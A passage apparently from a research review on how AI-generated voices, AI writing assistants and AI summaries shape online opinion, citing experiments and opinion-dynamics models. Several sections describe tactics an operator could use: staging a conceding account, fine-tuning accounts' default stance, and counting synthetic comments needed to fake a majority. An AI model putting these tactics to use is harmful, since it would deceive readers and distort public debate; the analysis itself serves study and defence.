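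Participants did not report that the arguments of several agents influenced them more as evidence. They knew that the speakers were AI, and Song and colleagues think that people see agreement between AI agents as repetition. The effect appears to have come from discomfort at being the only one who disagreed, which a host agent sometimes reinforced by announcing that the other agents all agreed. In a real thread, readers who take the accounts for people could feel the same pressure and also treat the agreement as evidence, which would make the effect larger than in this experiment. But readers can also leave a thread without answering anyone, which could reduce the pressure. The result needs a larger replication, because each group had only about 31 people and the difference was significant on only one of the two topics when the researchers analysed them separately.

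Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 people in the UK and US each join a group chat with three AI agents, and varied which agents agreed with them. Participants gave their opinion and confidence before and after each of four rounds. For some, all three agents always disagreed with them. For others, two agents took their side and one disagreed. In a third version, the two supporters switched to the opposing side, one in round three and the other in round four.

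On factual questions, three opposing agents changed opinions the most and the fastest, and a lone dissenter changed them the least. Confidence rose quickly when participants faced a united majority, and later when agents switched sides one by one, as if each switch were new evidence. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. The factual claims in the car-ban thread, about pollution or trade, may therefore be more vulnerable to synthetic consensus than the question of whether the ban is fair.

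The size of the changes overstates persuasion, because the clearest differences were in a measure that counted movement in either direction, and some participants moved away from the agents. Those who found them repetitive or scripted often inferred that the agents were coordinating and held their original view more firmly. Some participants also dismissed the agents on their own side as "yes-men" and took the lone dissenter more seriously.

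### The same number of posts from more accounts

A campaign with more accounts usually reaches more people, which makes it hard to tell whether the number of accounts matters in itself. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) held exposure constant in simulations where language models played the users. In each trial, 12 ordinary agents posted, voted on one another's posts and updated their opinions over six rounds. In every round after the first, each agent saw four ordinary posts and one campaign post, for a total of 60 campaign impressions per trial. One account wrote all the campaign posts in some trials, and four accounts did in others.

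Four accounts had no reliable advantage over one. On a scale from −3 to +3, four accounts moved opinions 0.06 points more than one in tests with four small models, and 0.04 points less in tests with three larger ones. Both differences could be due to chance. The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance and ran 448 trials, so the test would probably have detected a consistent effect of any size that matters.

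The result seems to conflict with Song and colleagues, who also held the content constant and found that three speakers had more influence than one. But Song's participants faced three opponents at once, whereas each simulated user saw one campaign post per round among four ordinary ones. The simulation therefore never showed anyone a united majority, which synthetic consensus requires. As Usman and Williamson state, the simulation also doesn't show how people respond, because language models do not feel left out.

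Much of a large network's advantage seems to come from reach. The averaging formula likewise depends only on the synthetic share, not on the number of accounts. Extra accounts help an operator stay under per-account posting limits and fill a thread. An operator who reaches each reader only occasionally may gain little from posting under more names.

### Perceived majorities and silence

A false majority can affect what people say without changing what they think. In 1974, the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the spiral of silence theory, in which people who believe they are in the minority speak less because they fear isolation. Their view then looks rarer than it is, which makes others who hold it even more reluctant to speak.

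Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, studied the effect in political forums on Reddit. They asked 58 active members whether they would post opinions that they held and thought the forum should allow, and collected 439 answers across twelve forums. Members who believed that most of the forum disagreed or was neutral were unlikely to post in 72.1% of cases, and were about half as likely to post as those who felt they were in the majority. The gap appeared on all eleven topics except drone warfare.

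The spiral of silence was weaker for upvotes, which are anonymous. Members would upvote 65% of the minority opinions they agreed with and 83% of the majority ones, and after controlling for other factors the difference was no longer statistically significant. The theory also includes a "hard core" who speak up even when they are in the minority.

This evidence shows only an association, because nobody manipulated what members believed about the majority. People who dislike arguing may also be quicker to assume that others disagree with them. The answers concern hypothetical posts. Zhao and colleagues found that 74% of links shared on the forum r/politics leaned liberal, compared with 59% of active members. This fits the theory, but the same gap would appear if liberals were more eager to share links.

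If the association is causal, a synthetic majority could become easier to maintain once it is established. Suppose 70 residents support the ban and 30 oppose it. Those who feel they are in the majority post one comment each, and those who feel outnumbered post half as many on average.

| Situation | Residents' comments for | Residents' comments against | Synthetic comments against needed for a visible majority |
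|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters feel they are the majority | 70 | 15 | 56 |
| Opponents feel they are the majority | 35 | 30 | 6 |

The operator needs 56 comments to make opponents look like the majority, but only 6 per round to maintain that impression after supporters fall silent. The share of residents' own comments in favour falls from 82% to 54%, although nobody has changed their mind. An opinion-dynamics model that treats comments as opinions would show a large swing in opinion. The example exaggerates the effect because it assumes that all residents react and that they judge the majority only from the thread, when many would also know their neighbours' views.

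### When both sides appear large

Two-sided synthetic discourse makes it harder to create a false majority. Suppose the thread above starts with 70 comments for and 15 against, and AI adds 100 to each side. The thread is then 60% in favour, and opponents who saw themselves as a small minority now appear to have many people on their side. If they then comment as freely as supporters, the residents' comments split 70 to 30, the same as opinion in the town. But the whole thread, at 57% in favour, would understate support by about as much as the original thread overstated it.

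Some evidence supports the idea that visible disagreement frees people to speak. Zhao and colleagues found that members who saw their forum as more diverse were more willing to post minority opinions, by roughly a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation of perceived diversity. The effect is modest compared with the gap of about 0.8 points between minority and majority opinions. A hostile exchange between two camps also may not make a forum's members seem more diverse.

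One dissenting voice can also weaken a united group's influence. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people predict facts such as a person's income with advice from one, three or five AI systems, each right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at judging when to rely on the advice. A flood of AI-generated arguments on both sides may therefore protect readers from a false consensus but make real agreement, among scientists for example, harder to recognise.

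Conflict can silence people too. Reddit users often give fear of personal attack as a reason for not posting minority opinions, and angry synthetic comments on both sides would raise that fear for everyone. Residents with mixed views would have the most reason to stay quiet, because both visible camps would disagree with them. The remaining comments would come disproportionately from the most committed people on each side, and the town would look more polarized than it is.

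If a platform mainly shows each group voices from its own side, both groups can believe they are the majority. Neither falls silent, and both may become more extreme, as Song's participants did when five agents agreed with them.

An operator who controls both sides can also decide who appears to win. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment in which people's liking for a topic changed more when they watched a humanoid robot persuade another agent than when the robot tried to persuade them directly. In a thread, one account could oppose the ban, argue for a while and then concede. The result may not carry over to comments, because the evidence on conformity to robots is mixed. One repeat of Asch's experiment with robots found no significant effect, and a later one did. But the tactic would cost almost nothing to try, and readers would see what looked like an open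 debate in which someone changed their mind.

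## AI as a participant in human groups and as an editor of human posts

Most of the synthetic voices discussed so far hold a fixed position, and AI writes everything they post. AI also enters discussions in milder ways. An AI participant can respond to others and adjust its messages, so it resembles the speakers in DeGroot's model more than a fixed speaker does. People can also post opinions that AI has drafted or polished. Their posts may then differ from their actual opinions, although opinion-dynamics models usually assume that the two match.

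### A description game with AI players

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of 24 developed a common description of an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, software paired the participants at random. Both partners wrote a sentence about the same tangram (a figure made of simple geometric pieces), then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned more money. The human players, recruited from Chinese universities, knew that some partners might be AI but not how many. The AI players were all copies of one Qwen model from 2025. The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity of the final descriptions, with 1 meaning that all were the same.

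| AI players | Human players | Final consensus | Change from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 | +8% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.53 | −23% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.73 | +4% |

The groups with 3 and 18 AI players reached similar levels of agreement within the group but settled on very different descriptions. With 3 AI players, the group used words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, it used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and comparisons with real objects almost disappeared. In groups that were at least one third AI, the humans moved further towards the AI players' initial wording than the AI players moved towards the humans' initial wording. In a questionnaire afterwards, humans in the group with the most AI players agreed less with the final description than those in the group with the fewest.

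The AI players were influential because they began with similar descriptions, being copies of one model, and changed their wording less from round to round than the humans did. The humans therefore kept meeting partners who described the shape in much the same way. To test this explanation, the researchers altered the AI players' instructions in groups that were one third AI. Telling them to keep their own wording lowered consensus by a further 9.6% but greatly increased their influence on the ideas in the final description. Telling them to imitate their partners reduced that influence and did not significantly change consensus.

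An averaging model would explain the dip at intermediate AI shares as two sizeable camps that had not finished merging after 40 rounds. But then the half-and-half group should have scored lowest, because 52% of its possible pairs were a human and an AI, compared with 46% in the group with eight AI players. Instead, the group with eight AI players scored lower. Chance could easily explain this, since Chen and colleagues ran only one group at each AI share. Their significance tests compare individuals within those groups and cannot show how much one all-human group would differ from another. The dip also disappeared when a smaller model played the AI roles in a group that was one third AI, because that model could not keep its wording consistent. The percentages at which AI players help, disrupt or dominate a group are therefore unlikely to hold in other settings. As in Centola's experiment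 on naming faces, players earned money by matching one another, so the results are better evidence about conventions than about political opinions.

### Mixed groups on a contested question

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) filled the 25 positions of a five-by-five grid with statements for and against the disputed claim that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. Each participant read the statements at one position and its neighbours, picked the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. A new participant took over the position in the next round. After eight rounds, a language model classified each statement as for, against or neutral, and the researchers measured polarization as the variance of these scores.

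The variance fell from about 1 at the start to 0.45 in the all-human network, an average of 0.36 in the all-AI networks and 0.20 in a network that was half human and half AI. Neighbours also agreed most in the mixed network. The researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each, so the ranking is preliminary. In the mixed network, statements denying the link with disease disappeared, and positive and neutral ones came to dominate. Polarization was low there because one side had vanished, and people on that side might not consider this an improvement.

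The instructions also favoured agreement, since participants chose what the group would accept, which may differ from what they believed. When Gaubert and colleagues told all-AI networks to give their own opinions instead, the final variance was 0.57. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether AI participants bring people's opinions closer together.

An AI participant can also widen a discussion. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a bot that joined ten-minute chats among four or five people about using AI in healthcare. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments that the researchers had compiled from a survey of 66 experts, then posted one that nobody had mentioned in a message beginning "Have you considered".

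In two preregistered experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, groups with the bot mentioned more distinct arguments than groups without it. In the first experiment, groups averaged 16.2 arguments with the bot and 14.7 without it. In the second, they averaged between 16.2 and 17.4 with the bot, depending on how the researchers presented it, and 15.4 without it. The effect was most reliable when the bot appeared as a moderator. Labelling it as AI made no significant difference to the number of arguments.

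The other results were less favourable. The bot did not make participation more even, so seeing a missing argument did not lead quieter members to speak more. In the second experiment, most groups with the bot rated their discussion as less representative of different perspectives than groups without it, although they covered more arguments. Vuk and colleagues did not include opinion change among their main outcomes. Their bot resembles a balanced synthetic voice, but it posted three short messages, chosen for their novelty, and did not argue for them. A flood of comments on both sides would mostly repeat arguments already in the thread.

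### The default position of a language model

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents in networks of 20 average their opinions when they listen to one another, as DeGroot's model describes. Each agent received a starting opinion for, against or neutral on a topic such as Bitcoin or veganism, and instructions on how much weight to give its own view and its neighbours' views. The agents exchanged messages over 80 rounds, and a separate model scored the messages.

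The agents usually reached near-agreement, but not on the opinion that DeGroot's model predicts. When the researchers sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, the model predicted the right category 32% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The final opinion depended mainly on the topic. Agents discussing veganism tended to end up in favour even when most of them had started against, and agents discussing Bitcoin could drift from support to opposition.

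DeGroot's model did predict how fast the agents converged. In theory, the disagreement halves every

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}$$

rounds, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute size, of the matrix of influence weights. For the three-person group of A, B and C, $\lambda_2$ is 0.5 and the formula gives one round, which matches the table in which A and C halved their distance from the final opinion in every round. The AI networks followed this formula closely. A researcher who looked only at how quickly agents came to agree could conclude that they were averaging one another's opinions.

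The mismatch arises because the agents are copies of one model. Training gives a language model a default position on many topics, and a prompt that assigns a different opinion only partly overrides it. Each message an agent writes is therefore pulled in the same direction as the messages of every other copy. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, represent this pull by adding a term to the Friedkin-Johnsen rule:

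$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_{\text{avg}}\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + \lambda_0\,u_i + \lambda_c\,c$$

Here $u_i$ is the agent's assigned starting opinion, $c$ is the model's default position on the topic, and the three $\lambda$ weights sum to 1. The researchers simulated groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Adding the default position cut the error in predicting the average opinion by up to 88%. Accounting for agents' starting opinions, or for a tendency to listen to like-minded agents, made little difference.

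Their estimates for one case show how little the starting opinions matter. For Qwen agents discussing climate change, the weight on the starting opinion was 0.004, the weight on the default position was 0.20, and the default position was 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1. If every agent hears the same average, the group's average settles at

$$\frac{0.004\,s + 0.20 \times 0.54}{0.004 + 0.20}$$

where $s$ is the average starting opinion. A group that starts at −0.5 ends at about 0.52, and a group that starts at 0.5 ends at about 0.54. The agents had reminders of their assigned opinions throughout the simulation, so forgetting cannot explain this. Probine and colleagues caution that the term may also capture effects of the prompts and of the method they used to score opinions.

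The strength of the pull depends on the model. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, analysed conversations between pairs of agents based on six models. They separated the effect of the conversation from the default position and from two other biases, the models' tendencies to agree with any statement and to be swayed by the opinion that opened the discussion. Overall, the default position explained most of the change in opinion. In the two more capable models, GPT-4o-mini and a version of Grok, the conversation mattered about as much or more. But those two models changed their opinions least, so their larger relative response to conversation partly reflects smaller biases.

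Brockers and colleagues also trained one model further on Telegram messages about climate change, with views ranging from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The model's default position moved towards the views in the messages. An operator can therefore use further training to change the position a group of AI accounts drifts towards, instead of relying on prompts to keep each account at a set position.

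The drift matters for two-sided synthetic discourse when accounts can adjust their positions. Suppose an operator creates equal numbers of accounts for and against a car ban, all using one model, and lets them respond to one another. If the model's default position favours the ban, the opposing accounts may gradually soften, and the discussion will look as though the supporters won the argument. Readers could not tell this unplanned drift from persuasion. An operator who wants lasting disagreement has to keep reminding the accounts of their roles, and even that was not enough in the simulations by Probine and colleagues.

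### Simulated populations as stand-ins for people

Researchers who study synthetic discourse often also use language models to simulate the human audience, as in the simulations of manipulators and of campaigns with one or four accounts described earlier. This is risky because models have default positions, and a simulated town may move towards them when a real town would not.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared 100 human groups with AI simulations meant to reproduce them. The human groups had discussed the Wason card selection task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each AI agent, based on a DeepSeek model, replaced one participant and started from that person's answer from before the discussion.

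Of the 45 human groups in which every member posted, 51% ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulated groups in the model's ordinary chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. The restriction matters because about a fifth of the human participants never posted, while the agents almost always did. Across all 100 human groups, the share ending in full agreement ranges from 24% to 57%, depending on how one counts silent members.

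Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy. When Shao replaced the puzzle's usual letters and numbers with neutral words, 99% of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. In another test, agents could not see one another's messages. Full agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it had come from the conversation. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%. Those agents reached the same answer without influencing one another because they were copies of one model, whose training data probably included the classic puzzle.

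The choice of language model can also change the results. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had populations of agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after every part has been replaced. They varied the size of the minority and how strongly the network connected like-minded agents, and repeated the simulations with two language models. Networks with more contact between the two camps generally converged more, as bounded-confidence and averaging models predict. But the two language models changed their opinions in different ways under the same conditions. Researchers who used only one could mistake a feature of that model for a general effect of network structure.

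Simulated populations, like the numerical simulations described earlier, are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how far human opinion would move. The language models in these studies were mostly small or from earlier generations, and results from Brockers and colleagues suggest that the pull of the default position may be weaker in more capable models. Researchers would need to repeat the tests with each new model, because a population that behaves like people in one study may not in the next.

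### Writing with AI assistance

AI can affect a discussion without having its own account. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. A control group had no AI, and the others had one of four tools: a chat assistant, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation.

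All four tools made comments longer. The chat assistant raised the average length from about 19 words to 29. People with the assistant or the suggested replies said AI would make them more likely to join online discussions. Only the conversation starters made participation more even.

Comments received more dislikes in every group with AI, and participants with the chat assistant or conversation starters rated the comments around them as less informative and of lower quality. Møller and colleagues also report that the quality of later conversation fell in threads where people used AI, even among those who did not use it.

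The suggested replies may also have affected which opinions people posted. The tool offered replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral, and users chose agreement 49% of the time (51% in the political discussion) and disagreement 21% of the time. People may simply have preferred to agree, and the figures do not show what they would have written unaided. But a one-click agreeable reply takes less effort than a reasoned objection, which would make a thread look more united than its participants are.

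AI suggestions can also change a writer's ideas before there is a draft to edit. *Reactive Writers* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 people who had written with AI and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and judging the AI's suggestions became a central part of writing. Writers often looked at suggestions before they had worked out what they wanted to say, then developed the suggested ideas. They did not notice this influence, and felt in full control because they could always change the text.

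### Readers' impressions of AI-assisted writers

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest test of whether posted words reflect the speaker's opinion. In the main study, 1,501 people in the UK each gave their views on three political proposals as a rating, as bullet points and as a paragraph. An AI model then wrote its own version of the paragraph from one of these. Participants could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, and then chose between it and their own. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI.

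Writers edited the AI's version only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and about half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better. Yet on scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the same writer 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 23.4 points more informative from the AI-assisted paragraph than from the writer's own. The differences were smaller but did not disappear when the AI was given the writer's full paragraph to rewrite or improve.

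Writers whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than three. Moussaïd and colleagues found that people respond to a speaker's confidence when deciding whether to change their minds. If AI makes nearly everyone sound sure, readers lose a way to tell who holds a firm view and who is undecided.

Most writers objected to the idea of AI making their views seem more extreme, but in a follow-up with 669 writers, pop-up warnings about this had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration either. The researchers also trained a model to predict how readers would perceive a paragraph's position, had the AI generate several versions, and chose the one whose predicted position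 was closest to the writer's own. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 59% to 49%. The method had also reduced the text's confidence and clarity, which writers liked.

The distortion also affected readers' opinions. In an experiment with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further towards the writer's position than human paragraphs did. The advantage was 2.9 points where AI assistance had greatly changed how the writer came across, and close to zero where the change was small. Röttger and colleagues note that people may edit more carefully when more is at stake, and that readers who know a writer have other information about them.

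Opinion-dynamics models can represent this by separating what a person believes from what others hear. Suppose AI editing exaggerates each opinion $x$ by moving it 10% further from the midpoint of 0.5, so that someone at 0.6 sounds like 0.61. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.2 on innate opinions, a town with an average of 0.6 would otherwise stay at 0.6. With the exaggeration, it settles at

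$$0.5 + \frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{1 - 0.8 \times 1.1} \approx 0.67$$

The editing therefore strengthens an existing majority, whereas equal numbers of synthetic voices on both sides weaken it. If two groups whose innate opinions average 0.6 and 0.4 hear only their own members, the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.33. If both groups hear everyone equally, the exaggerations cancel in the average and the gap stays at 0.04. The 10% figure is only an illustration, because readers in the study rated how extreme a writer seemed, not the writer's exact position.

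### A consistent lean in AI edits

An edit can also favour one side. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, or draft posts from human-written arguments, while preserving the author's meaning. Software trained on human-written examples then scored each text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

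All nine models shifted opinions in a consistent direction on many topics. For example, one of Google's Gemma models made posts more favourable to every topic except atheism, whichever side the author took. Models from different families tended to lean the same way, possibly because they learned from similar text. Different writing assistants may therefore nudge people in similar directions.

A model's stated opinion correlates only moderately (0.41) with the bias in its edits. On atheism, the models expressed positive views when asked directly but tended to make posts more negative when editing them. A test that asks a model for its opinion could therefore miss the bias it introduces as an editor.

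The scores depend on how closely a text resembles typical posts for and against, so a change of style could look like a change of opinion. The researchers checked this by adding ideological instructions to the prompts. As the instructions became more conservative, the lean in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. This result supports the scoring method, although human readers did not judge the edits.

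### AI as an "invisible neighbor"

Tsirtsis and colleagues extend the Friedkin-Johnsen model to calculate what happens when such edits spread through a network. In their version, people hear an altered form of what others think. In the simplest case, the AI turns an opinion $x$ into

$$f(x) = m\,x + (1-m)\,\nu$$

where $m$ is the fraction of the original opinion that survives the edit and $\nu$ is the AI's neutral point, the one position it leaves unchanged. Opinions below $\nu$ move up and those above it move down. The effect on the network is the same as if everyone had an additional contact who always expressed the opinion $\nu$, which the researchers call an "invisible neighbor".

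Suppose AI edits every post with $f(x) = 0.9x + 0.08$, so $m$ is 0.9 and the neutral point is 0.08/0.1 = 0.8. One edit turns an opinion of 0.5 into 0.53, a shift of 0.03. Now let the average innate opinion be 0.5, let $\lambda$ be 0.2, and let everyone hear the same average. Once opinions have settled, the average must satisfy

$$x = 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8\,(0.9x + 0.08)$$

Collecting the terms gives $0.28x = 0.164$, so $x \approx 0.586$. The network has moved by 0.086, nearly three times the shift from one edit.

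The shift grows because the AI edits each new round of posts. In the first round, people hear 0.53 instead of 0.5 and move up slightly. Their next posts start from the higher opinion, and the AI raises them again. The pull of innate opinions eventually balances the pull of the edits. In general, the final shift equals the shift from one edit multiplied by

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

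| Weight on innate opinion (λ) | Multiplier | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 6.6 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.51 |

In this example, the network amplifies the bias only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.47. If people have no innate opinions, the whole population ends at the AI's neutral point, as it would at the position of a single fixed speaker in DeGroot's model.

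The result also matches the earlier formula for synthetic voices, with $1-m$ in place of the synthetic share $b$ and $\nu$ in place of the voices' average position $q$. Editing everyone's posts with $m = 0.9$ has the same effect as a synthetic share of 10% whose average position is 0.8. But the platform has no fake accounts to find and remove, because every author is a real person who approved the text. If AI edits only 60% of posts, chosen at random, the effect matches that of a 6% synthetic share, and the average settles at 0.56.

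An editor's bias remains even when both sides use the same editor. In the example, a post fully against becomes 0.08 and one fully in favour becomes 0.98, so an equal mix of the two averages 0.53 instead of 0.5. An editor with a neutral point of 0.5 would favour neither side, but it would weaken a majority. With the same $m$ and $\lambda$, a town with 70% support would end at 64%, the same result as when balanced synthetic voices supply a tenth of what people hear.

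Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on real networks, including one of about 80,000 Twitter users, with editing patterns estimated from the Gemma model's edits. The average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's bias, by up to 8.9 times the average shift from one edit. The effect was greatest when people gave little weight to their innate opinions and the two sides were almost equal in size, with the AI favouring the smaller one. Nobody has observed such a shift among real users. The simulations assume that users who adopt the tool have it edit every post, and that their innate opinions never change. If people come to believe what they have posted, as *Reactive Writers* suggests can happen when AI suggestions supply the ideas, the final shift could be larger.

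### Summaries and explanations

Platforms can also use AI to summarize what others have said. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) tested such summaries in two preregistered experiments on simulated social media. The summaries improved the quality of people's comments without consistently making them more toxic or negative. They also made people less likely to engage with the threads and brought comments closer in meaning to the summary. Commenters who read the same summary can therefore share its mistakes, like the residents in the earlier example who had all read the same newspaper article.

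Some summaries also report numbers. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of summary with 144 people reading simulated discussions. One described the main arguments, and the other showed the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. These percentages are calculated from comments, so synthetic comments can easily change them. In the earlier example, residents' comments were 82% in favour before AI added 100 comments to each side. A summary of that thread would report 60% in favour. Readers might trust this figure more than their own impression of the thread, because the platform supplied it.

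An explanation can shift a reader's view of a post without changing the post. X, formerly Twitter, has an "Explain this post" button that uses its AI model, Grok, to provide context. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited it by running X's published instructions on 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed abortion. They collected 1,170 claims from Grok and classified them with another language model.

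For the posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of the claims backed the author's position and 10% opposed it. For the posts opposing abortion, more than half of the claims backed the author's position and 4% opposed it. The researchers then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. Without the one that told Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", neither the difference in support nor the difference in opposition was statistically significant.

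The sample was small and covered one topic. The researchers queried Grok through its API rather than the button, and did not test whether the explanations changed readers' opinions. The audit is therefore better evidence of a platform's control over what users read than of any effect on their opinions. An operator of synthetic accounts has to create them, keep them active and avoid detection, whereas a platform can alter what millions of users read about one another's posts by changing a sentence in the AI's instructions. Publishing those instructions made this audit possible.

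For more than two years, LinkedIn offered an AI tool for improving posts, but it discontinued the tool shortly after Tsirtsis and colleagues submitted their paper. They argue that EU law is unlikely to prevent the biases they found. The AI Act treats systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, but writing assistants are not intended for that. Its disclosure rules for AI-generated text mainly cover publishers informing the public on matters of public interest, and would rarely apply to a platform that edits its users' posts.

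## Trust when speakers may not be real

In opinion-dynamics models, a speaker's influence weight does not change when others doubt that the speaker exists. Real readers can give less weight to accounts they suspect are fake, and how much less they should give depends on what they use a comment for. A reader can check an argument about bus capacity without knowing who wrote it, but a comment used as a vote or as testimony ("my shop lost a third of its customers") has value only if a real person holds that view or had that experience.

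### A rational reader

Suppose a reader has no idea whether the car ban will help or harm the town's shops. Each real commenter backs the correct side 60% of the time. Each AI commenter picks a side at random, and the reader cannot tell which commenters are real.

If every voice is genuine, a comment saying that the ban will help is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the ban will help as if it will not. The reader should therefore multiply the odds by 1.5. If a fraction $h$ of the voices is synthetic, the multiplier is

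$$\frac{0.6(1-h)+0.5h}{0.4(1-h)+0.5h}$$

In a thread where every comment is genuine, ten net voices (ten more comments on one side than on the other) give a reader odds of 58 to 1 in favor of that side. The table shows how many net voices it takes to reach the same odds at higher shares of synthetic comments.

| Synthetic share of voices | Multiplier per voice | Net voices needed | Typical thread with that lead | Genuine comments in it |
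|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Half | 1.22 | about 20 | about 200 | about 100 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.04 | about 100 | about 5,100 | about 510 |

To stay as informative, a thread has to grow much faster than its number of net voices, because random comments also shrink the true side's percentage lead. When nine-tenths of the voices are synthetic, the true side gets only 51% of the comments. Residents then have to write 500 genuine comments to give the reader as much information as 50 used to. In an averaging model, each voice's influence weight should fall roughly in proportion to the genuine share.

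The calculation depends on synthetic voices choosing sides at random. If the reader knew that an operator had posted exactly 100 comments on each side, the remaining lead would all come from residents, and each comment in that lead would count in full. If the reader has no idea how the synthetic voices divide, counting may be useless. Suppose half the voices are synthetic and 55% of all comments say the ban will help. The synthetic voices could be evenly divided and the ban will help, or 70% of them could say it will help when it will do harm. Both cases produce 55%, so a longer thread would not help the reader tell them apart.

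Doubt also protects people from a one-sided campaign. In the earlier example, residents gave their innate opinions a weight of 0.2, and opposing voices that supplied 30% of what they heard cut support for the ban from 0.70 to 0.32. If residents halve the weight they give to everyone they hear and move it to their innate opinions, the weight on innate opinions rises to 0.6 and support falls only to 0.58. But they also learn half as much from their neighbours.

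### Readers who do not discount, or discount one side

Many people do not seem to suspect that a message was written with AI until somebody mentions it. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* describes two experiments in which participants who knew nothing about a message's source assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer. Heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than others, which surprised the researchers.

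Readers who mistake synthetic replies for residents' replies can become almost certain of a random result. If all 300 replies in a thread were synthetic and each took a side by chance, one side would lead by 18 or more in about a third of such threads. A reader who believed residents wrote every reply would treat a lead of 18 as odds of nearly 1,500 to 1 in favor of the leading side.

Other readers may discount only the side they dislike. Here, that means assuming half the voices on that side are random, so each counts for 1.22 instead of 1.5. The table gives the resulting belief that the ban will help, for readers who start at 50%.

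| Reader | 10 comments for, 10 against | 20 comments for, 10 against |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts nobody | 50% | 98% |
| Discounts everybody | 50% | 88% |
| Discounts only opponents of the ban | 89% | 99.8% |
| Discounts only supporters of the ban | 11% | 49% |

A balanced thread pushes the two one-sided readers far apart, and each added pair of comments, one for and one against, pushes them further. The reader who distrusts supporters would treat a thread with twice as many supporters as opponents as a tie. The readers polarize without any persuasive argument, since every comment could be just a yes or no.

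In *You are a Bot!* (2023), Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner studied Twitter users who called each other bots. They found that these accusations increasingly serve to discredit and dehumanize opponents in political discussions. They also raise the problem of people dismissing human opinions as "bot chatter".

Private suspicion looks more reasonable. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) analysed over a million checks that people made between 2020 and 2023 with Botometer, a free tool that scores how automated a Twitter account appears. Accounts that several people checked had higher bot scores, and Twitter was more likely to suspend them.

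The accounts people checked were usually well established. The median checked account was 1,418 days old, compared with 728 for Twitter accounts in general, and had almost four times as many followers. Only 4.4% of checked accounts were a month old or less, against 9.2% of the comparison group. Most had recently been active. A resident who has posted about traffic for years may therefore attract more suspicion than a new synthetic account. The logs don't record why people checked an account, and they end in mid-2023, when convincing AI-written accounts were still new.

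### Trust in a single message

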